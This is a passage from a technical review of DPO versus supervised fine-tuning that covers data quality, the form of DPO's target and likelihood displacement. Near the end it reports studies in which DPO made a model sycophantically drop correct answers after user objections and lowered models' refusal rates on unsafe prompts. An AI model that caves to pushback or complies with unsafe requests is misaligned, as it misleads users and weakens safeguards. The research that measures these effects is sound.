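Length seems to explain little of the gain on UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO gained 4.2 points with a length correction and 3.7 without it. On Arena-Hard, it gained 4.0 points with a style correction and 4.9 without it. The results on the Anthropic dialogues have no such correction, and two of the four DPO dialogue responses that Rafailov and colleagues print ran to the length limit. Some of the 53 wins in Xu and colleagues' experiment could therefore reflect longer responses. In the study of expert answers, the two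 models that received the new SFT examples wrote responses averaging 340 and 335 words, so length cannot have hidden or created a difference between them.

How β was tuned matters less for the dialogue results than for those on the other datasets. Xu and colleagues tried three values with Llama and obtained reward scores of 0.609 at β = 0.05, 0.611 at 0.1 and 0.597 at 0.2, all well above the SFT model's 0.532. They also chose the best of several batch sizes for DPO. For UltraFeedback, Zhong and colleagues used β = 0.1, whereas Liu, Liu and Cohan's models did best at 0.01 or 0.02, so a search might have increased DPO's lead. On TL;DR, Rafailov and colleagues barely tuned β. They also report no search over learning rates or training lengths for fine-tuning on the chosen summaries, so a better-tuned likelihood baseline might have improved on the SFT model.

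## How does the quality of the preferred responses change the comparison?

Fine-tuning on chosen responses trains a model to imitate whoever wrote them, so it should help when the writer is better than the model and hurt when the writer is worse. DPO learns from the difference between two responses, which may be useful even when both are poor. Since 2024, several groups have trained the same model both ways on responses of different quality. Some of their experiments include a model trained further on the chosen responses alone, a baseline that most earlier comparisons lacked.

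### Strong responses

In early 2024, Sharma and colleagues asked whether DPO looked good only because the SFT data used before it were weak. Many open models of the time first learned to imitate responses from GPT-3.5 and then learned from preference labels by GPT-4, a stronger model, so the second stage might only have made up for weaknesses in the first.

The experiments used about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations with responses from GPT-3.5, and added responses from GPT-4 and Claude to the same prompts. The two-stage pipeline first fine-tuned a pretrained model on a teacher's responses to 10% of the prompts. For each remaining prompt, a critic (GPT-4 or Claude) chose the better of two responses, one from the teacher and one from the fine-tuned model, and DPO then trained the model on these pairs with β = 0.05. This pipeline was compared with SFT on a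 teacher's responses to all the prompts, using AlpacaEval win rates against an older GPT-3 model. The critic also served as the judge, with the same instructions in both roles, which should have favoured DPO.

With GPT-3.5 as the teacher, DPO raised the win rates of most base models by more than ten points. But SFT on the critic's own responses, without preference data, matched or beat the two-stage pipeline for every base model.

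That comparison changes both the data and the loss, because the DPO pairs contained no responses from the critic. In a fairer test, GPT-4 was both teacher and critic, so every pair included a GPT-4 response. DPO then gave little or no improvement over SFT on GPT-4's responses to all the prompts. The result was the same for Llama 7B with Claude as both teacher and critic. Sharma and colleagues searched over learning rates for SFT but used a single learning rate and β for DPO, so better tuning might have helped DPO somewhat.

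"A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models" concludes that DPO on AI feedback clearly beats SFT only if the pretrained model is strong enough and the critic is more capable than the teacher. The evidence for the first condition comes mainly from Llama 7B, which gained little from GPT-4's feedback. The researchers swapped preference data between models to check whether Llama's data explained this. Llama won 45.0% of comparisons after training on pairs with its own responses and 47.6% after training on pairs with Mistral 7B's. Mistral won 68.5% with Llama's pairs and 71.1% with its own. Changing the base model shifted the win rate by more than 20 percentage points, while changing the pairs shifted it by less than three.

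A simulation with 100 possible responses illustrates the second condition. A strong teacher's responses centre on the 80th percentile of true reward and a weak student's on the 40th. One learner imitates 500,000 of the teacher's responses. To train the other, the researchers drew 500,000 pairs of responses from the student, labelled them by true reward, fitted a reward function and computed the RLHF optimum at β = 0.1. The imitator's responses vary more but earn a higher average reward. The preference learner improves on the student but stays well below the teacher, because the student's pairs contain hardly any responses as good as the teacher's. With a lower β, the preference learner could in principle move further from the student, but it would also exploit errors in the fitted reward.

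The simulation shows why labels on weak responses are a poor substitute for a strong teacher. It is less relevant to the runs in which GPT-4 was also the teacher, since every pair in those runs contained a strong response. For those runs, Sharma and colleagues suggest that the base models' internal representations may have limited how much more the models could learn. They also warn against applying the result to human feedback. People often find it easier to recognise a detailed, insightful answer than to write one, so human-written SFT data may be worse than the responses human judges prefer.

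### Weak responses

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested the opposite case. They removed from UltraFeedback all responses by models that Chatbot Arena rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and trained two Llama 3 models on the rest. In a separate experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated the chosen responses itself and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated the rejected ones. The table gives averages over eight benchmarks.

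| Model in training | Writer of chosen responses | Before | SFT on chosen | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Weaker models | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Weaker models | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | The model itself | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |

DPO's gains are small, and most of the difference between the methods comes from imitation making the models worse. Imitation cut the larger model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 24.9 to 8.9. In the last row, no chosen response was better than what the model could already write. When Geng and colleagues reversed the labels in that experiment, the average fell to 63.2, so the gain depended on which responses were labeled as preferred, not on extra training in general.

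The gains were larger with Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had been through SFT but not DPO. Its developers' preference data used responses from models of up to 72 billion parameters and GPT-4o labels that cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but, instead of using a judge, always labeled a response from Qwen 2.5 3B as preferred over one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Training on these pairs raised Tülu's average over eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 after training on the original data.

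These responses were weak only on average. Qwen 2.5 3B scores 57.5 overall, about the same as Tülu before DPO, but it scores 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, where Tülu scored 31.2. Tülu may therefore have learned some mathematics from a model that was better at it. The evidence from Llama 3.2 3B is clearer because that model scores no higher than Tülu on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems (75.7 to Tülu's 76.0). DPO on pairs in which its responses were preferred to those of a 1B model still raised Tülu's score to 81.5.

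Geng and colleagues then built datasets from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. DPO's gains grew with the difference in quality between the paired responses until it reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, and then levelled off. Improving the chosen responses also stopped helping much once the model that produced them was about as good as Tülu. SFT helped only when that model was stronger than Tülu, and it gained less from the 72B model's responses than DPO did from the 3B model's. Tülu had already been trained to imitate humans and GPT-4o, so more imitation could add little. Sharma and colleagues started from models with no instruction tuning, which probably explains much of the difference between the two papers' results.

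Not every difference between the paired responses helped Tülu. It got worse when DPO trained it to prefer the 72B model's responses to those of the 32B or 14B model. Both responses in these pairs were far better than Tülu's own, and DPO made both less probable.

Later work mostly confirms the contrast between the two methods. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Tülu-3-8B on responses from Qwen3 4B, paired with worse ones from Qwen3 1.7B. Imitating the better responses lowered scores on almost all tasks, while preference tuning raised overall performance. However, both methods used the same hyperparameters, which may not suit both losses equally well.

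Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, found the same pattern with reasoning traces, the long working-out that some models produce before they answer. SFT on traces from the weak s1-7B made Nemotron-8B worse, while SFT on traces from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 made it better. DPO improved it by similar amounts with traces from either model.

Lee and colleagues also sorted mathematical answers from a smaller Nemotron model by correctness and ran DPO on each combination. Preferring correct to incorrect answers raised accuracy from about 71.1% to 73.0%, but oddly, preferring incorrect to correct ones also raised it, to at least 71.9%. They infer that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning and not in the final answer. That would explain the gain from the reversed pairs only if the traces with wrong answers contained better reasoning, which is hard to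 believe. The differences are small and may partly be noise.

### What DPO converges to

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derived a formula that helps to explain these results. Suppose that for each prompt the chosen response comes from a distribution $p_w$ and the rejected one, independently, from $p_l$. If a pair contains the responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, the odds that $y_1$ is the chosen one are

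$$\frac{p_w(y_1)\,p_l(y_2)}{p_w(y_2)\,p_l(y_1)}$$

These are Bradley-Terry odds in which each response's score is $\log(p_w/p_l)$. Putting that score into the formula for the RLHF optimum gives DPO's target:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_w(y\mid x)}{p_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Independence holds when two separate models write the responses, but not when a judge picks the winner of two draws. The resulting error can be small. In the example with A and B at β = 1, the formula gives A a probability of 0.735, and the correct value is 0.75.

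SFT on the same data targets $p_w$ itself. DPO starts from the reference model and raises the probability of whatever is more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones, even if it is rare in both. The two targets coincide if β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, because $p_l$ then cancels $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. With a smaller β, DPO's target favors what distinguishes chosen responses from rejected ones more strongly than $p_w$ does.

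Geng and colleagues demonstrated this with an easily counted trait, the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 headings per response on their test prompts. They trained it on responses with fixed numbers of headings.

| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on responses with 9 headings | 24.6 |
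| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both responses with 3 headings | 6.1 |

No response in the DPO data had more than three headings, yet the model ended up writing 81, making almost every word a heading. So DPO can extrapolate well past its data, but the preference pairs contain no information about when to stop.

The formula predicts this kind of overshoot. Suppose the number of headings follows a Poisson distribution, with a mean of 3 in chosen responses, 2 in rejected ones and 5.9 in the reference model's. The optimum is then another Poisson distribution, with a mean of $5.9\times1.5^{1/\beta}$. That is about 9 headings at β = 1, 13 at β = 0.5 and 340 at β = 0.1. SFT on nine-heading responses also produced far more than nine, so overshoot isn't unique to DPO.

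Geng and colleagues prove a result about the effect of quality in logistic regression. The student is a linear classifier trained on chosen labels from one teacher and rejected labels from a weaker one, and both teachers may be worse than the student. The training loss is simplified, with no reference model and no β, so each step moves the student, on average, along the better teacher's weight vector minus the weaker teacher's. This difference points partly toward the true weights because the better teacher is closer to them. It also contains the teachers' errors, but in high dimensions these are nearly unrelated to the student's own, so with high probability a limited amount of training improves the student.

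How much the student improves depends on the teachers' errors. If a student has an accuracy of 79.5%, its teachers have 70.5% and 59.7%, and all three models' errors are unrelated, the student peaks at 79.8% even with unlimited data. If training never stops, it falls to 57.5%, below both teachers. If the two teachers instead make errors in the same direction, most of the error cancels in the difference between them, and the student can reach 87%. This may be one reason to pair models from the same family, which probably share many faults.

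### The DPO stages of Olmo 3 and Instella-MoE

Olmo 3, a family of open models released in November 2025, includes reasoning models trained with delta learning. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes preference pairs in which Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen reasoning trace and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. The developers trained an intermediate 7B model with DPO on these pairs and, separately, with maximum-likelihood fine-tuning on the chosen traces alone. The table shows the model's average score over ten benchmarks and four of the individual scores.

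| Benchmark | SFT model | More SFT on chosen traces | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten | 70.3 | 64.5 | 72.9 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 58.8 | 52.8 | 66.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.0 | 55.1 | 72.6 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 76.1 | 72.6 | 75.5 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 79.7 | 76.0 | 75.2 |

More imitation lowered all ten scores, while DPO raised seven. DPO did slightly more damage than imitation to instruction following.

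Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen traces here, averages 83.2 on these benchmarks, almost 13 points more than the model in training. SFT should therefore have helped, according to Geng and colleagues' rule that it does so when the writer is stronger. The developers conjecture that the traces were worse than those the model had already imitated during SFT. If so, comparing new responses with the old training data is a better guide to whether SFT will help than comparing them with the model's current ability.

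The DPO model also solved more AIME problems than the SFT model when each had up to 32 attempts per problem, so DPO did more than raise the probability of answers the SFT model would already have found. The DPO model was a better starting point for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. After 1,000 steps, the average score was 74.1 with a DPO stage and 71.9 without one, although each figure comes from a single run.

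Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) report in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* that DPO on Olmo 3's preference pairs initially left AMD's open model Instella-MoE less accurate than it had been after SFT. The same recipe did not harm a conventional model. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to 6 of 64 small networks, called experts, in most layers. A load-balancing mechanism keeps adjusting the router so that all the experts are used. The mechanism's settings suited earlier stages with much higher learning rates (the peak rate for SFT was over a thousand times that for DPO), so the routing drifted during DPO.

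After DPO with load balancing on, 54% of tokens had a different top expert than after SFT, compared with 5% when it was off. With it off, DPO also improved helpfulness while preserving reasoning ability. The original failure therefore came from load balancing rather than the DPO loss or the preference pairs, but the final scores alone would not have shown this.

### Unwanted differences between two writers

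DPO's target contains the whole ratio between the two distributions, and two models differ in more than quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, showed how superficial traits can give the label away. If the chosen model's responses have some trait with probability $p_c$ and the rejected model's with probability $p_r$, the trait alone identifies the chosen response with an accuracy of

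$$\frac12+\frac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

For example, if the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, bullet points alone predict 75% of the labels. More pairs from the same two models don't weaken this shortcut.

Researchers regenerated the responses in the Olmo 2 1B preference data, using a single pair of models for each new version. The original data contain responses from many models, labeled by a language-model judge. Training on the original data raised the 1B SFT model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while training on the single-pair versions lowered it by 0.14 points on average. The pattern was similar for six other models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, where single pairs gave small gains at best. During DPO training, the models ranked the single-pair responses correctly far more often than the original ones, so they were learning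 to predict the labels without getting better at the tasks.

Length was one likely shortcut, since the chosen response was longer in 82% of pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B, compared with 55% in the original data. Pairs from the Olmo 2 family showed no such bias, but for one pairing of Olmo 2 models, a simple classifier could still distinguish chosen from rejected GSM8K answers well by formatting alone. Drawing the responses from nine models, still without a judge, raised the average gain for Gemma 2 2B from 0.82 to 2.00 points and for Qwen2 1.5B from 0.55 to 1.45. It did not improve Mistral 7B's average, and all these gains were well below those from the judged data.

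These results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who matched the original data's results for Tülu and also for Olmo 2 7B (55.0 against 54.8). Curci and colleagues used other generators, mostly smaller or older models and a length-normalised version of the loss, and nobody has yet determined which difference matters. Their evidence that style caused the poor results is indirect, because they did not retrain after removing the stylistic differences.

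The unwanted trait can also be a behaviour. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied Olmo 3 7B Instruct, the version that answers without long reasoning. They asked it factual questions that it answered correctly, then objected to the answer in eleven ways. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO.

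Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B wrote about half of the DPO data, and the 32B model gives in to such objections 22.5 times as often as the 0.6B model. After DPO on that half alone, the trained model gave in 35% of the time. Reversing the labels lowered the rate to 0.6%, far below its starting value. SFT on the chosen responses raised the rate less than half as much as DPO did. These results fit the formula, since DPO amplifies the ratio between the two writers, while SFT copies only the writer of the chosen responses. Over 15 pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' rates explained 76% of the variance in the trained model's rate.

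A developer could not have predicted the problem by reading the data. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn, and Blank and colleagues found just 11 examples in which a user corrects a fact. The model does not wrongly accept the correction in any of them. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious examples had little effect.

### Chosen quality against rejected quality

Pan and colleagues varied the quality of the preferred and rejected responses separately. For every UltraFeedback prompt, they collected five responses, ranked them with a reward model, and trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on different pairings. They also fine-tuned the same model on the best responses alone.

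| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| DPO, second-worst over worst | 25.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 | 56.1 | 79.3 |
| DPO, best over second-best | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
| DPO, best over worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| SFT on best | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |

SFT on the best responses gained 23.1 points on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 23.8 for DPO. This suggests that much of DPO's gain on such benchmarks can come from good chosen responses. The rejected responses mattered more on MMLU, IFEval and TruthfulQA, where DPO led SFT by three to five points.

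In DPO, the quality of the chosen response mattered more than that of the rejected one. Changing the chosen response from the second-worst to the best added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, while changing the rejected response from the second-best to the worst added 2.9. In further tests, using better chosen responses while keeping a similar quality gap between chosen and rejected responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening that gap with the same chosen responses added only 0.8 to 1.4.

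Pan and colleagues' conclusion that chosen quality dominates seems to contradict the finding that weak pairs work as well as strong ones, but the data conflict less than the conclusions do. In their experiments, training a model to prefer the second-worst responses to the worst still doubled its AlpacaEval 2 score, so it learned a good deal from poor chosen responses. Geng and colleagues found that the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses stops mattering once it is large enough, and that gains are smaller when the chosen responses come from a model much weaker than the one being trained. The choice of benchmark matters too. On GSM8K and IFEval, training with the best chosen responses beat training with the second-worst by only about one point. Geng and colleagues averaged over many tests of this kind, whereas Pan and colleagues drew their main comparisons from AlpacaEval 2, where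 a judge compares open-ended answers.

Pan and colleagues also argue that it is unreasonable to expect DPO to produce responses much better than the chosen ones. Their formula implies this when β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, but the experiment with headings shows that it isn't true in general.

They identify one case in which DPO nearly turns into SFT, where the chosen responses are fixed and the model itself writes the rejected ones as training proceeds. The gradient of log-probability, averaged over a model's own responses, is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. As long as all pairs have roughly equal weight, the push against rejected responses therefore cancels out, leaving the SFT gradient and a weak KL penalty. In their test, this form of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and SFT scored 35.8, and the two differed by less than one point on each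 of the other four benchmarks.

### Model size

The quality of a response relative to the model also changes with the model's size. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 Instruct models of four sizes on GSM8K and measured the percentage of test problems each solved.

| Parameters | Before | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.6 | 34.0 | 34.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 31.2 | 54.4 | 49.1 |
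| 3 billion | 10.7 | 18.4 | 14.4 |
| 7 billion | 75.8 | 76.4 | 83.9 |

SFT did better at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and DPO did better at 7 billion. Li attributes the reversal to scale, but the two methods used different data. SFT trained on the dataset's reference solutions, while DPO trained on pairs of answers that the model had generated itself. The self-generated answers improve as models grow, while the reference solutions stay the same. A 1.5B model that solves a third of the problems can learn a lot from correct solutions, but a 7B model that already solves three quarters has less to gain from imitating them. One would therefore expect the change in relative data quality to produce this reversal even if the losses behaved the same at every size.

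Formatting also accounts for part of the scores. The main metric requires answers in a fixed format, which is why the untrained 3B model scores only 10.7%, compared with 62.9% when answers are extracted more leniently. At 7B, lenient extraction would raise the SFT model's score by 3.9 points, closing about half of its gap to DPO if DPO's score stayed the same. Li also trained the 7B models with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added parameters, but fully fine-tuned the smaller models in the table. This difference probably matters little, since LoRA and full fine-tuning gave similar results at 3B.

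The methods also scored nearly the same on harder problems. On MATH, the 1.5B models scored 27.0% after SFT and 26.5% after DPO. Running SFT on the chosen responses from the self-generated pairs at each model size would show how much of the reversal on GSM8K is due to the loss function.

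## Why does DPO often make the preferred responses less likely?

During DPO training, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses often fall together. The rejected ones fall faster, so the margin widens and the loss improves even as the model becomes less likely to write the preferred responses. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement, because the probability that the chosen responses lose has to go to other responses. Fine-tuning on chosen responses maximises their log-probability directly, so it cannot have this effect on its own training data unless the optimisation goes wrong. *DPO-Shift* (2025) compares models before and after DPO and reports a dramatic drop on test data too, for both chosen and rejected responses.

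DPO can make the preferred response less likely because its loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-ratios. In the earlier numerical example, an update that made both responses less likely almost halved the loss, and subtracting another 20 from both log-probabilities would not change the loss.

These drops can look worse than they are. If a 200-token response loses 20 units of log-probability, it becomes about 485 million times less likely, but the probability of each token falls by only about 10% on average.

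The DPO loss allows the chosen response to become less likely, but the cause of that drop needs a separate explanation. A softmax turns a model's scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to sum to 1. If every response had its own score, as in the earlier example with "blue" and "green", a DPO step would always make the chosen response more likely. Real models compute every probability from the same parameters, and explanations for displacement differ over which part of this sharing causes it.

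### Pairs that share most of their words

One early explanation is that DPO can make the chosen response less likely when the two responses in a pair differ in only a few tokens. According to Razin and colleagues, the 2024 paper *Smaug* by Pal and colleagues showed this in controlled settings.

When two solutions to a mathematics problem differ in only one number, the upward push from the chosen solution and the downward push from the rejected one cancel on the words before that number. The words after it are also the same, but their contexts differ slightly. If the model gives the next word a probability of 0.9 after the right number and 0.8 after the wrong one, the chosen solution raises that word's score in proportion to 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, while the rejected solution lowers it in proportion to 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Because the contexts are so similar, both pushes act on nearly the same internal state,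 and together they make the word less likely in both solutions. The right number becomes more likely, but it is a single token and dozens of shared ones may follow it, so the chosen solution can become less likely overall.

A model already fine-tuned on the chosen solutions is particularly likely to give them lower probability after DPO, because it has learned to continue correct text with more confidence than incorrect text.

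### Similar internal representations

A model can represent two responses similarly even if they share few words. At each position, a language model condenses the prompt and the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, the unembedding, and the token's score is the inner product of the two. Razin and colleagues analysed how these vectors change during training, starting with one-token responses.

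A DPO step moves the hidden embedding along the difference between the chosen and rejected tokens' vectors, which can raise the score of a token with the opposite meaning more than that of the chosen token. Suppose, for example, that vectors have two coordinates, the first of which measures agreement, and that "No" is (−2, 1), "Never" is (−3, −1) and "Yes" is (2, 1). Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction (1, 2). The score of "Never" changes by −3 − 2 = −5, as intended, but that of "No" changes by −2 + 2 = 0 and that of "Yes" by 2 + 2 = 4. This happens because "Never" is the more emphatic refusal, so moving away from it moves the embedding towards agreement. Training also adjusts the tokens' vectors in a way that favours the chosen token, and the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

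Razin and colleagues tested this on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They fine-tuned three models for one epoch on the preferred one-word answers, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts. It also lists notable tokens whose probability rose.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Gains with the same meaning | Gains with another meaning |
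|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" | None listed |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another form of "no" | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" | None listed |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other forms of "no" | "Yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" | None listed |
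| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other forms of "sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The "other forms" differ only in capitalisation or a leading space. Llama's fall from 0.99 to 0.03 is the largest in the table, but it is harmless because the model still answers yes. The damage occurs where the two answers mean much the same thing. Because the experiment uses one prompt and one-token answers, it also shows that displacement can occur without long responses or many conflicting examples. Limited model capacity is an unlikely cause too, since a model with 8 billion parameters should be large enough to fit a single pair.

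For longer responses, the analysis leads to a measure of similarity that Razin and colleagues call the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $h_w^{(k)}$ be the hidden embedding from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the chosen response, and $h_l^{(k)}$ the corresponding one for the rejected response. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\Big\langle \sum_k h_w^{(k)},\ \sum_k h_l^{(k)}\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_k h_w^{(k)}\Big\|^2$$

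If the chosen response's embeddings sum to (3, 1) and the rejected response's sum to (3, 2), the CHES score is 11 − 10 = 1. If the rejected response's embeddings sum to (1, 3), the score is 6 − 10 = −4. A higher score should mean a larger fall in the chosen response's likelihood. The exact formula for the rate of change weights every pair of embeddings separately, but the weights were mostly positive in practice, so the CHES score sets them all to 1.

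To check the prediction, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by their scores, took sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each set separately. For every model they tried, the likelihood of the chosen responses fell more on sets with higher scores and rose on the lowest-scoring sets. They repeated the test with edit distance, the measure Pal and colleagues had suggested, which counts the changes needed to turn one response into the other. Edit distance did not predict displacement, because the chosen responses became more likely on almost all of these sets, including those with the most similar wording. So the argument about shared words may be right for pairs that differ in one number without explaining much of what happens on ordinary preference data.

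The CHES score also depends on response length. In Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the inner products between embeddings of different UltraFeedback responses are positive, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms and raises the score. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response does tend to be the longer one. Some of the score's success may come from length, since a long rejected response also gives DPO more tokens to make less likely. For filtering data, Razin and colleagues switched to a version that divides by the response lengths.

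### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024) proposed a different mechanism in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. It begins when training lowers the probability of an already unlikely output.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The most likely one has a probability of 0.70, the chosen one 0.25 and the rejected one 0.05. A gradient step that only pushes the rejected response down, with a step size of 1, changes their scores by +0.70, +0.25 and −0.95. The scores of the other two responses rise in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely response gets the largest increase. The exponentiated scores change by factors of 2.01, 1.28 and 0.39. Multiplying the old probabilities by these factors gives 1.41, 0.32 and 0.02, and dividing by their sum, 1.75, gives the second row of the table.

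| | Favourite | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| After pushing the rejected response down | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| After also pushing the chosen response up | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |

The chosen response lost more probability than the rejected one, and everything they lost went to the most likely response. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is stronger when the rejected response is already unlikely. If the probabilities had started at 0.35, 0.15 and 0.50, the same step would have raised the chosen response from 0.15 to 0.18.

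The last row of the table is a serious objection to using this to explain DPO. DPO raises the preferred response and lowers the rejected one at the same time, and the two effects on the model's most likely response cancel. Razin and colleagues prove that if responses have one token and the hidden embedding is fixed, the preferred response never becomes less likely.

In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), Ren accepts that the effect cancels in this case but argues that it does not over a long response. If the chosen response begins "I think" and the rejected one "I don't believe", both pushes act on the same distribution only at the point where the wording first differs. After that, the contexts become less alike, and the upward push offsets less and less of the downward push on each rejected token. Ren tests the argument with a toy model that predicts each of 16 tokens from the previous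 one. Training on random sequences with upward pushes alone flattened the model's distributions, but training on paired sequences with equal pushes up and down made them more peaked.

Ren also tracked real models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 pairs from the Anthropic dialogues or UltraFeedback. During ordinary fine-tuning, the chosen responses became steadily more likely, while paraphrases of them became more likely at first and less likely later. When DPO followed, nearly everything Ren measured started to become less likely, including the chosen responses and strings of randomly ordered words that resemble neither response. The probability moved to a sequence that Ren built by taking the model's most likely token at each position in the chosen response. This sequence became more likely throughout DPO training, although it need not be grammatical.

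These measurements fit the squeezing effect well. They also suggest that the fall gets worse over time because DPO keeps making the rejected responses less likely, and the squeezing effect is stronger when the response being pushed down is already unlikely. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adds that the downward updates grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. To counter this, it proposes an optimiser that penalises such curvature.

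The two accounts differ on where the probability goes. In the squeezing effect, it goes to whatever was already likely. In Razin and colleagues' analysis, it goes to tokens whose vectors point in the direction of the difference between the two responses. Both effects can occur in the same model, and no experiment described here measures how much each contributes to an ordinary DPO run.

### Why some fall is to be expected

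Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q\**, argue that the chosen responses *should* become less likely in the usual recipe. Their argument rests on an identity that holds for any trained model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]=-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

The left side is the average implicit reward of the reference model's own responses. The right side is zero before training and negative once the model changes at all. Fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen responses, as was done for the Anthropic dialogues, makes those responses typical of what it writes, so their average log-probability has to fall during DPO.

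When Pythia-2.8B was fine-tuned on TL;DR before DPO, the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected responses both declined. Without this initial fine-tuning, the implicit rewards of the chosen responses stayed above zero. However, Razin and colleagues saw the chosen token's probability fall in models that had skipped initial fine-tuning, so it cannot be the only cause. The identity also isn't specific to DPO, since it applies equally to RLHF and anything else that moves a model away from its reference.

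The argument also applies to reference models that never trained on the chosen responses. Suppose a reference model writes three responses equally often, their rewards are 2, 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. The formula for the RLHF optimum gives them probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The middle response beats the worst one in 73% of comparisons, so it is often the chosen response, but the optimal model writes it only about a third as often as the reference model does. If the dataset consists of independent pairs from the reference model with Bradley-Terry labels, the average log-probability of the chosen responses is 0.50 lower under the optimal model than under the reference model, and that of the rejected responses is 1.59 lower. A training log would show displacement, even though the model has reached exactly the solution that DPO aims for and gives the best answer 87% of the time.

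A chosen response is only the better of two, so a model that has learned to write something even better should produce the chosen response less often. According to a related rule in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a single DPO training step makes a response more likely when its true chance of winning a comparison is higher than the current model implies, and less likely when that chance is lower.

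### When the fall does harm

Whether displacement matters therefore depends on which responses become more likely. Razin and colleagues call it benign if those responses are as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse. The chosen response's log-probability is the same in both cases, so a developer cannot tell them apart from the training log alone.

Their main example of the harmful kind is an attempt to make two models refuse unsafe requests more often. They took unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, had each model write two responses to every prompt, and used a judge model to identify refusals. They ranked refusals above answers that complied, and used a reward model to choose between two refusals or two compliant answers. DPO on these pairs lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusals also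 became rarer on held-out unsafe prompts. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness, so the usual tension between helpfulness and safety does not explain the drop.

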